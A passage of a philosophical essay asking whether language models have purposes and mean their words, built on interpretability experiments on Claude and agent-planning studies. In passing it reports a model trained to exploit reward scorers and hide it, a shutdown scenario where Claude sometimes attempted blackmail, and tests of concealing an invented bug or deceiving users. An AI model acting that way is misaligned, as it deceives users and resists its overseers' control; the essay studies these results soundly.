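| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

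The results were similar across eight passages. Claude could say that the text was French while continuing it in Spanish. The researchers had changed only its activations on the question, so it could still draw on the passage, which may be how it kept to the right language.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, including the ones where exchanging it made no difference. So a word's presence in the lens does not show that it affects the output. The same caution applies to some of the study's more dramatic examples. In one, the researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens as it began to reply, even to "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a model without this training. They look like traces of a lasting objective,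 but unless someone shows that removing them changes the model's behaviour, they could have as little effect as "Spanish" had when Claude continued the passage.

Line width is the clearest case of steering without words. When Claude continues a passage whose lines all break at about the same width, it breaks its own lines there too, so it must keep some count of characters. But the lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed it from F to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

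Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired it (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In their theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, while routine processing carries on without this. They therefore see the character count as a neat example of information moving from routine use to general availability when a task requires it.

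To test more generally what depends on verbalisable representations, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest at each position. They kept those for words Claude was likely to write next, so that the deletions wouldn't simply stop it from writing them. In the most severe version, which covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude's translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find an answer in a passage nearly as well as before. Its predictions of ordinary text also changed much less than its answers to two-step questions.

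### A word, a concept or a sentence?

The lens can only return a list of tokens, so its output would be in words even if Claude didn't think in words. The list also has no grammar. If the lens returned "divorce", "guests" and "conversation" for the host, we couldn't tell whether she wanted to keep her guests off the divorce or get them talking about it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may combine its concepts in ways the lens can't detect. The lens also works poorly for anything that takes more than one token to name. "Blackmail", for example, shows up as "black".

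The researchers tried to extend the method. One version averages a model's activations just before it would produce a given word, however many tokens the word has. When the researchers used this version to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", the model described the composer of *Swan Lake* as German. A more elaborate version uses a second model to propose phrases that match an activation. When Claude had read emails that would let it blackmail an executive, the proposals included "personal leverage over him". A phrase like this looks more like a thought than a list of words does, but the researchers had trained the second model to produce phrases of a fixed length, so it would have produced them whether or not anything in Claude was structured like a phrase.

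Even a single word in the lens may not stand for a word in the model. When Claude had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" made Claude write the Chinese for "long". If "big" were just an English word that Claude was preparing to write, it is hard to see why changing it would change an answer in Chinese. It is easier to understand "big" as a concept that the lens labels with the closest token.

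A single concept can also take part in many different inferences. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in Claude's internal representations, the same swap led Claude to give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries, but in only 76 of 192 across all the categories they tried, and never for numbers. Either Claude works with small numbers in some other way or the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

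Butlin, Shiller and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, make a similar point in their response to the study. A model has separate tokens for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but it may have only one concept of a dog, and perhaps another of a dog as the one that bites. The lens might work because some of its many tokens happen to lie near some of the model's concepts. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure of the suggestion in the study's title that these representations form a single system in which each can affect the rest.

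They also warn that some of the results could arise because the lens selects states that have a large effect on later text. This can't be the whole explanation, since the method doesn't guarantee that the unspoken word "spider" will control a sum about legs. But the answer in every reasoning test was a word, a number or a letter. A state that shaped the tone of a whole reply but had no convenient name would be difficult to find with the lens, and the tests were not designed to look for one.

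The effects may also vary between models. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, and two students repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. They replicated what Nanda considers its core claims, though the effect on reports was weak. For two-step questions, swapping the unspoken idea worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suspects that the model was too weak or that they made a mistake, but the couplet result has so far been shown only in Claude.

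Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole questions, such as "what does it mean". In a result not reported in the original study, the researchers found that these tokens appeared in the lens when the model read something ambiguous, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When they suppressed the tokens, the model was more likely to miss the pun and praise the nutritional value of eggs. If this preliminary result holds up, the tokens may stand for the model's attempt to interpret the sentence. They may also just be a sign that it is confused.

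So far, the evidence fits the concept requirement better than the language requirement. Claude's silent reasoning seems to go through states that work like concepts and that it is ready to name, but nobody has found a sentence in that reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the connection with words may exist because such a model can only write tokens. They predict that a model that also produces images might reason partly in a visual form. If so, the link between thought and words in Claude comes from what it was built to produce, and we can't infer that every system with a purpose needs that link.

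### Is line width a purpose?

If matching a line's width counts as a purpose, then a purpose can steer a model's text without being in words or even close to them. Claude controlled its line breaks accurately while the lens showed no numbers.

However, the character count seems more like the way the host grips the dish than her reason for passing it. Claude's task was to continue a passage, and breaking lines in the right place is part of doing that well. The same goes for writing in Spanish. The host speaks English all evening, but she wouldn't mention it if someone asked what she was doing.

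The experiment in which rats stopped pressing the lever once they no longer wanted the pellets suggests a way to test whether Claude matches the line width out of habit or to meet a goal. Researchers could give Claude a reason not to match the old width, for example by telling it that the continuation will be printed on a narrower page. If matching is a habit, it should persist, at least for a while. If Claude adjusted its lines, a goal would be controlling the width, and researchers could check whether numbers now appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues varied what they asked about the width but not whether Claude had any reason to keep to it.

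I suspect the numbers would appear, since they did whenever Claude had to do something new with the count. But this wouldn't show that all purposes are verbalisable, and we risk making that true by definition. Gurnee and colleagues call processing "automatic" when it doesn't need verbalisable representations, and they suggest this could define the term for language models. If we also assume that nothing automatic is done on purpose, no experiment could find a purpose that doesn't appear in the lens. They admit they can't yet predict which tasks will need these representations, so we have no independent way to separate automatic processing from the rest.

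### Purposes on the page

A model can also literally put its purpose into words by writing it down. In *SWI*, Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025) had language models state their intent before analysing a problem. The models did better at summarising, answering questions and mathematics than when they answered directly. This improvement alone doesn't show that the stated intent guided the answers, because writing almost anything relevant first gives a model more steps to work in. The models could also do the tasks without stating an intent, though less well.

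Writing out the reasoning can make a much bigger difference. In a small experiment in *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026), a model with seven billion weights solved 5.5% of 200 school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 53% when it reasoned in writing first. The deletion experiments suggest that writing helps partly because the model can store on the page what it would otherwise have to keep in its activations. With its strongest verbalisable representations deleted, Claude did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

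Written reasoning can therefore help to produce an answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model got there. The researchers who studied Claude's rhymes in 2025 also asked it how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers found one process in its activations that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the way people invent explanations for their own behaviour.

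Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked Claude to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then prefilled its reply with the option it didn't favour. In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for that option. A reader would have taken the argument for Claude's reasons, although the researchers had made the choice. Just after the prefilled words, "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the lens than when the researchers had prefilled the option Claude preferred. The model seems to have registered the conflict internally, but the text didn't show it.

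In other cases, what a model writes does seem to reflect what affects its behaviour. In one fictional test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In 71% of runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that this was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed its representations of words like "fake" and "fictional", Claude mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its suspicion had apparently helped restrain it, but even without that suspicion Claude usually refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

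Nanda points out that removing those representations may instead have worked by stopping Claude from writing that the scenario was fake, and that writing this may be what makes a model behave well. In that case, the sentence would be Claude's reason more than a report of it. He still expects the suspicion had some effect of its own, because Claude hadn't attempted blackmail even in the original runs where it wrote nothing about a test.

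The host can talk to herself, but she has nothing quite like a model's written reasoning, which stays in its context, word for word, for the rest of the reply. A purpose written there can keep steering the text even if the activations that first produced it have changed.

### Training on an answer nobody asks for

If a model reasons silently with things it is poised to say, then changing what it would say if someone asked should change what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

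1. They let the model work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it partway through each one.
2. At that point they added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write a thoughtful answer while it could see principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to give that answer.

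The researchers didn't train the model on how to continue the tasks, and they didn't ask it to reflect during the later tests. In one test, it had to report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. In the other, it had instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to bring in higher fees. An automatic grader scored the replies from 0, for disclosing the deception, to 1, for going along with it. The training had strengthened the model's representations of words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", and the researchers also repeated both tests with those representations removed.

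| Model | Invented bug | Deceptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Before training, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the test with the invented bug, removing the words undid almost all the improvement and had no effect on the original model. So the training seems to have worked through those representations, even though the model never wrote a reflection. In the other test, removing them undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse, so that result is harder to interpret.

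Nanda liked the technique but thought it gave little support to the study's main claims, since several theories about language models would have predicted its success. The removal test is better evidence than the improvement. Still, the researchers had instilled these principles by training the model to talk about them, so it is not surprising that the principles ended up in a form close to speech, and a purpose acquired another way might not take that form.

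The result also shows how words could matter to a purpose without being present each time it has an effect. Suppose the host's mother used to ask her after every party whether she had been kind to her guests. The host might never think of the question at her own table, but years of being ready to answer it could have changed how she treats a friend who is getting divorced.

Teaching a model reasons can change how it behaves in situations unlike those in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. A model trained on cases that closely resembled the test did better on the test but not in separate audits. It had apparently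 learned what to do in cases of that kind, much as the host with the glaring father had learned when to offer potatoes.

Such success is not typical. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model can therefore learn to state a principle without that principle affecting what it writes in situations its training didn't cover.

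## Do these inner states amount to intentions?

A state can steer what someone says without being an intention. If the host is tired, her remarks get shorter, but her tiredness isn't a purpose. Researchers have found states in language models that set a task or prepare a rhyme, and these might be more like her tiredness than her aim of sparing her friend.

On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams compares such states with five marks that philosophers associate with intentions. He considers function vectors, which set a task such as giving opposites, and the features Claude used to prepare the word "rabbit" before writing the line containing it. He doesn't treat the marks as a definition, since a state in an animal or a model could have some and lack others. In such cases, he thinks there may be no clear answer to whether the state is an intention. The table gives his verdicts.

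| Mark | What it requires | Function vectors | Planned rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to bring something about | Yes, with complications | Yes, with complications |
| Reach in time | It can concern later acts as well as the next one | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Abstraction | It can leave the details open | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Commitment | It settles what to do | Weak | Weak |
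| Planning | It leads to means and limits other plans | Little studied | Fairly good |

### Directing and describing

Inserting either kind of state into a model changes what it writes, so both direct behaviour in a simple sense. But philosophers also use "function" in a stronger sense, to mean what something is there to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function in this sense, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived.

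In its first round of training, a model predicts text that people have already written, and its predictions never become part of that text. This training could therefore have favoured a state for "rabbit" because the state made predictions more accurate, and its power to steer a poem would be a side effect. Later training often rewards text that the model has produced, so it can favour a state because of how the state steers that text. Williams concludes that some models may have directive states in the stronger sense, and others only in the simple sense. GPT-J, one of the models in which researchers found function vectors, had only the first kind of training, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had both.

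A model also reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. While it reads a list of opposites, a function vector may only represent what the pairs have in common, much as the observant guest notices what the host is up to. The same state may begin to direct the output once the model starts writing, and its earlier role needn't count against calling it directive at that point. If Anscombe's detective gave his list to someone to shop from, his record would become a set of instructions even though its words stayed the same.

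### From a line of verse to an evening

People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years, but the states in models cover a much smaller range. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports Williams's finding that both kinds of state can concern something at least ten tokens ahead, which he takes to suggest that longer distances are possible. Ten tokens is about a line of verse, though, while the host's purpose lasts through an evening in which her guests may say tens of thousands of words.

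Abstraction is easier to find. Someone who intends to get a well-paid job hasn't decided which job, or what she will wear to the interview. A function vector for opposites similarly leaves open which word the model will produce.

In planning, an intention has to affect other intentions. If the host intends to go to Portugal next summer, she has to buy tickets at some point, and she can't agree to look after her sister's dog that week. Claude's rhyme has something like the first effect. Williams compares the way the required sound brought up "rabbit" and "habit" to the way an end leads to suitable means. The rhyme doesn't have the second effect, since Claude had no other plans for it to rule out.

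### Settling the matter

Williams bases his account of commitment on that of Michael Bratman, who held that people need commitments because they can't work everything out again at every moment. According to *Proactive AI* (2026), Bratman and his colleagues treat plans as partial commitments that limit what an agent still has to think about.

The host's wish to spare her friend and her curiosity about the lawyer can both last all evening, but her intention determines which one guides what she says. She won't reconsider just because someone mentions a house, although she would if her friend said she wanted to talk about the divorce. According to *Proactive AI*, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later worked out formal conditions under which an agent may drop a goal because its beliefs have changed.

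Bratman took intentions about the future as his central case. *Control* explains that if we start with what a person is doing now, we can easily assume that her intention consists only of beliefs and desires, and then assume the same about her plans. A commitment is easiest to see when time passes between the decision and the act, so it is hard to detect in one line of verse.

In the rabbit poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and Williams thinks both influenced what Claude wrote. Because the program picks tokens with some randomness, Claude might also end the same poem differently another time. By contrast, someone who intends to spend her holiday in Denmark doesn't also intend to spend the same week in Thailand. Williams concludes that these states bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one. He suspects this may be hard to avoid in networks that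 always have many features active at once, because a bias is good enough for most of what they do.

The randomness is weaker evidence against intention than it looks. The host might have chosen differently if a slightly different thought had come to her first, but this doesn't show that she never committed to her choice. The relevant question is whether a model can still choose a different ending after it has started writing. Once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", ending the line with "habit" would make no sense, so the words already written have helped to settle the ending, even if no single state in the model did.

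Friedman and Duede raise a different objection, suggesting that a rival rhyme could serve as a backup plan. People often keep a second plan in mind, and it affects how they carry out the first. Someone organising a picnic may choose a park near a café in case it rains. The original experiment gives this suggestion some support, because when researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led sensibly to "habit". But a backup plan is meant for when the first plan fails. If Claude sometimes ended on "habit" when nothing had gone wrong with "rabbit", then "habit" would be a competitor rather than a backup.

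Williams calls the overall result mixed, but he and several colleagues are more positive in a paper on art. According to its abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, they consider three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

### Agents that write down their plans

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and shows it the results. A coding agent may write a list of steps, carry them out, test its program and revise the list. Like written reasoning, the list stays in the model's context, so it could supply the lasting commitment that the rhyme lacked.

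Some of this commitment comes from the agent's builders. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that some systems have the model write a complete plan and change it only when something goes wrong, while others have it decide at every step. Committing early risks failed actions if the model's assumptions are wrong, but deciding at every step is slower because the program must run the model more often.

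Having a plan in view doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans for tasks in simulated homes, on websites and in software repair, then act one step at a time with the plan in front of them. The models carried out the planned steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

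The models were worse at keeping to longer plans. In the simulated homes, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, to plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%, and almost never to longer ones. These figures are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human judges on a sample of 100 runs, and the judges agreed only slightly better with each other.

A model that skips a step may still have the same goal. The host might decide to ask about Portugal, then offer potatoes instead because Sam has his mouth full, and still have the same purpose. The check measures only whether a model follows a list of steps, which is just part of what Bratman meant by commitment.

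Still, holding the model to a plan helped a great deal. DeepSeek-V4, one of the three models, succeeded at 44% of the household tasks without a written plan and 48% with one. Its success rate rose to 84% when the surrounding program divided each task into subgoals and assigned them to separate workers. Trying several plans and picking the best result raised the rate to 92%, though some of that gain came from having more attempts.

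People also rely on things outside their heads to keep them to a plan. A man who intends to catch the 8:15 train sets an alarm, and he still intends to catch it while he is asleep. But he set the alarm himself, whereas Oota and colleagues built the program that kept DeepSeek-V4 to its subgoals, which makes it harder to attribute the commitment to the model alone.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, reports a starker result. An agent playing a game never abandoned its plan when a separate program stored it, and abandoned it at essentially every step without the store. The evidence is weak because only two runs without the store produced a usable score, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs. Without the store, the agent also couldn't see the plan, which the software worked out separately for comparison, so it is hard to say that the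 agent abandoned it.

### The useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for a goal more directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way across grids to a marked square. In one version, a locked door blocked the route and the model needed a key. It collected the key and reached the square in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs.

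The model behaved much like the host, who stops steering the conversation when the friend leaves the table. It mostly left the key alone when there was no door, so in that sense it mostly treated the key as a means of opening the door. But the key still attracted it, since 75% of the moves that didn't take it closer to the marked square took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association.

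They also trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. At best, the reconstructions got about 75% of squares right. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often moving towards a goal but had its location wrong, rather than moving without a purpose. Some of the agreement must be luck, however, since two of the four possible directions often lead towards the same square.

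The activations also contained information about future moves. From them, the researchers could predict the model's next move 42% of the time before it wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. They could predict its first five moves exactly only 7% of the time, and predictions of that length became less accurate after the model wrote out its reasoning. Arghal and colleagues propose that the model may have been concentrating on its next step by then.

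None of this shows that the decoded plans caused the moves. When the researchers altered the activations one layer at a time at the positions they had decoded, the model's choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at positions where the model was reading the grid or about to answer. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than of an inner state that works as an intention. It also used short tasks, so it leaves open whether a goal would persist over hours of work.

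### One agent or many?

We can't easily attribute a purpose to something that behaves differently whenever we rephrase a question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious threat to the view that chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but they are uncertain whether chatbots have stable dispositions to act.

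Some of the evidence Goldstein and Levinstein cite comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the part of the person receiving offers. They take such results to suggest that chatbots can adapt to other agents. The result is only suggestive, because the model might instead have been continuing a text in which generous offers had already come up.

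They find coding agents more impressive because these agents work through many steps and try again when something fails. But they raise three complications. Users set an agent's goals, the agent often starts each session without memories, and its training may have given it a set of tendencies with no overall order.

The first two problems seem less serious for intentions than for a lasting character. A waiter gets his aims from customers, but he still intends to bring the soup. The host's purpose lasted one evening, and a host who would forget everything by morning could have had the same purpose. The patchwork is more of a problem. If a small change to a prompt makes a different tendency take over, nothing has settled the conflict between the tendencies, and commitment was supposed to settle such conflicts.

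Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the charge of instability. Each conversation might contain a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to finish a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the behaviour. The second reply needs independent support, because we could explain almost any answer by saying that the model thought it would please someone. That is as uninformative as saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for tests of how well a chatbot's strategies hold up when the prompt changes.

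### The feather and the bird

Friedman and Duede argue more broadly from Williams's mixed result that examining a model's inner states one by one is the wrong place to start. They borrow an example from neuroscience: nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists. Similarly, researchers studying electric fish found the mechanism that filters signals from prey only after watching the fish hunt and using signals like those that prey produce.

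Friedman and Duede apply this to beliefs as well. A lawyer may act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Either a belief or an assumption would guide what she says in court, so finding a state that guides her speech wouldn't tell us which of the two it was. We would have to see whether she still relied on it at home, or when the stakes changed. They think current methods for reading a model's activations are too coarse to make such distinctions.

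They would study chatbots by varying the conversation, including the instructions, the tools and what has already been said. In one study they describe, language models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and choices shifted. Researchers can report this without deciding whether the models believed anything.

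Behavioural evidence has limits too. The two hosts who asked about Portugal made the same choice in every case the formal definition considered, though only one was thinking of her friend. Friedman and Duede accept that looking inside a model can be useful. Their criticism is strongest where researchers have changed an internal state but not the model's reasons. Researchers could change those reasons by telling Claude, after the first line of the poem, that the reader's pet rabbit had just died. If "rabbit" were part of a plan to please the reader, the word should then lose its influence. News that it was raining shouldn't have that effect. This test would show whether the planned word responds to reasons as an intention does.

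### Whose intention is it?

Even a state with all five marks might not be the model's own intention. People write documents for purposes that a model never sees. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that a model can still infer something about the person who probably wrote a text, and that what it infers can influence what it writes next the way a person's communicative intentions influence what she says. He claims this only in "a specific, narrow sense".

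Suppose we give a model a transcript of the dinner that stops just after someone mentions a removal van, with the host about to speak. A model that has inferred her purpose should predict that she will offer potatoes or ask about Portugal. The observant guest made the same inference, but it only led him to expect an interruption, whereas a model generating text produces the remark it predicts. Its description of the host's purpose then selects the words, much as a detective's list of a shopper's purchases would guide someone who used it to shop.

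The experiments with rhymes and opposites show that inner states steer text, which supports part of Andreas's claim, but they don't show that those states are estimates of what an author wants. If he is right, that would also help explain why models are unstable, because a different prompt suggests a different author.

But the host wanted to spare her friend, and the model that continues her transcript has no friend at the table. The model may only be playing a character, a view whose best-known defender is the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. An actress playing the host would offer potatoes at the right moments without protecting anyone. On this view, a chatbot that says it wants to help you is likewise playing a character who wants to help you.

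The comparison works less well when we ask what the performer wants. The actress has aims of her own, such as giving a good performance and getting home on time, and she can stop acting. Nobody has found a second set of aims behind a chatbot's character. A model playing an assistant can also use tools to do real things, such as deleting a file, and the character's goal may explain why it deleted that file and not another. Saying that the model is only playing would then do little to help us predict what it will do next.

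Later training also makes the character more settled, so that a model plays the assistant most of the time. Some of the experiments on Claude suggest that the assistant then has a point of view that differs from the text it is given. One sign is the "BUT" that became prominent in Claude's activations after researchers had prefilled an option it didn't favour. If Claude had only inferred the author's opinion from the text, it would have had nothing to object to. In the constitution experiment, changing what the assistant was ready to say about its conduct also made it more honest when nobody asked about it.

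Goldstein and Levinstein report that the philosopher Raphaël Millière is more sceptical. He argues that such training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, and doesn't teach a model to weigh principles against each other. The useless key is a small example of an older habit persisting alongside an assigned goal. But a purpose can be one's own even if training produced it. The host's concern for her friends may have come from her mother's questions after parties, yet it is hers partly because it affects how she treats different guests on different evenings. Similarly, an assistant's concern for honesty would have to carry over from one conversation to another to be its own.

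## Can a model mean something by what it says?

A system could have purposes and still not mean anything by its words. The host's wish to protect her friend, for example, is a purpose but not a communicative intention in Grice's sense, because she would rather nobody recognised it. So even if some of a model's inner states are intentions, they may not be communicative intentions.

Suppose someone asks Claude what the capital of Spain is, and Claude answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain". We can ask whether this is a true English sentence, and whether Claude meant that Madrid is the capital of Spain. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) uses this exchange to argue that the two questions can have different answers.

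### The octopus on the cable

In the best-known argument that language models don't understand what they write, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from a definition of meaning as a set of pairs:

M = all pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i

For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intends by it. A listener first works out what the words conventionally mean, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to infer what the speaker wants. If a host says that the potatoes are getting cold, her words are about temperature, but she wants people to eat. Text contains only the expressions, not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone can't learn how the two are related, or even what the words conventionally mean.

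They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies to the other, though it has never seen anything on land. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts writing the replies itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get such replies, though it couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. Then an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here. In their view, its earlier messages seemed meaningful only because she supplied the meaning herself.

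Bender and Koller put the bear question from their story to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so training on text has achieved much more than the story suggests. But Bender and Koller could answer that these models were trained on many accounts of people escaping from bears. Their argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text, and many chatbots have since also been trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

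The claim that text holds too little information is the weaker part of the argument. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that statistical analysis often recovers facts that are not explicit in the data. In early word models, the lists of numbers for "man" and "woman" differed in roughly the same way as those for "king" and "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine.

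Text also seems to reveal something about people's intentions. People who show a chatbot a finished project may want recognition or an evaluation. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell which the user wanted from the activations of six models, and also from versions with only the first round of training. Three of the six models still tended to respond to the surface of the message, for example by criticising the code of someone who wanted recognition. Recognising a user's intention is also different from having one, and the octopus might likewise learn which messages call for praise.

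However, recovering patterns in text doesn't by itself connect "Madrid" with a city. Grindrod imagines training a model on an elaborate artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model would probably learn to continue text in that language very well, so skill at prediction can't be what makes words refer to things.

### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

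1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

So Claude's sentence about Madrid is neither true nor false, even though the same words would be true if a geography teacher said them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, what she had in mind determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners understood something else.

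They think this applies to language in general. A five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall is "quite tall" only if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so the speaker's intention has to determine which conventions apply.

They don't require the speaker to put these intentions into words. Sita's intention is implicit, and she might not be able to state it. A thought involving her concept of the animal leads her to speak, and that is enough for her to intend to talk about the animal. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the language requirement, and they require much less of speakers than Grice did.

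They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. The program that splits text into tokens does not consider which pieces are meaningful, and it gives "bat" the same number whether the word means the animal or the club. The same kind of network can process amino acids or brain scans, and they see no way for the network to represent that its input is language. Models are trained to predict tokens and pick them partly at random, so a model may contradict itself from one reply to the next.

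The point about "bat" is true only of the model's input, because the model's layers then take the surrounding text into account. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the numbers for "racket" in one direction near words like "tennis" and in another near words like "din". They also cite evidence that models distinguish quite fine differences in a word's meaning.

The experiments on Claude are harder to reconcile with the second premise. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of France with its representation of China, it named China's capital. If an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and what someone says, Claude seems to have one. To defend the premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to deny that the inner state the researchers replaced was about France.

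One argument is that training on text can't give a model the English meanings of its words. A language could have the same words and grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as a model trained on English, so nothing in the training would favor the English meanings over the others.

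Such people are hard to imagine, though. If they used "Spain" to mean Portugal and "Madrid" to mean Lisbon, they could still write that Madrid is the capital of Spain. But they would also write that Madrid is near the sea, because Lisbon is, and English speakers don't write that. To keep the texts identical, "near", "sea" and many other words would have to change their meanings too, in a way that still fitted these people's lives. So text doesn't strictly rule out other interpretations, but this doesn't mean that many sensible ones remain.

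If chatbots' replies are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the replies to an ant's trail that happens to look like the sentence about the bat. A person can read the trail by pretending that an English speaker wrote it, which gives the trail what they call ersatz meaning. Someone who asks Claude for the capital of Spain can read its reply the same way and learn the answer. But an ant's trail would state a fact only by luck, whereas chatbots get that answer right every time. Something in Claude must keep its answers accurate, and the pretence doesn't explain what that is.

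### Words that keep their meaning

Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing mostly from how people speak.

Someone in a quiz wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by mistake she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She loses the point because she has said something false. She didn't intend to talk about rats, but "rats" still meant rats. In another example, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

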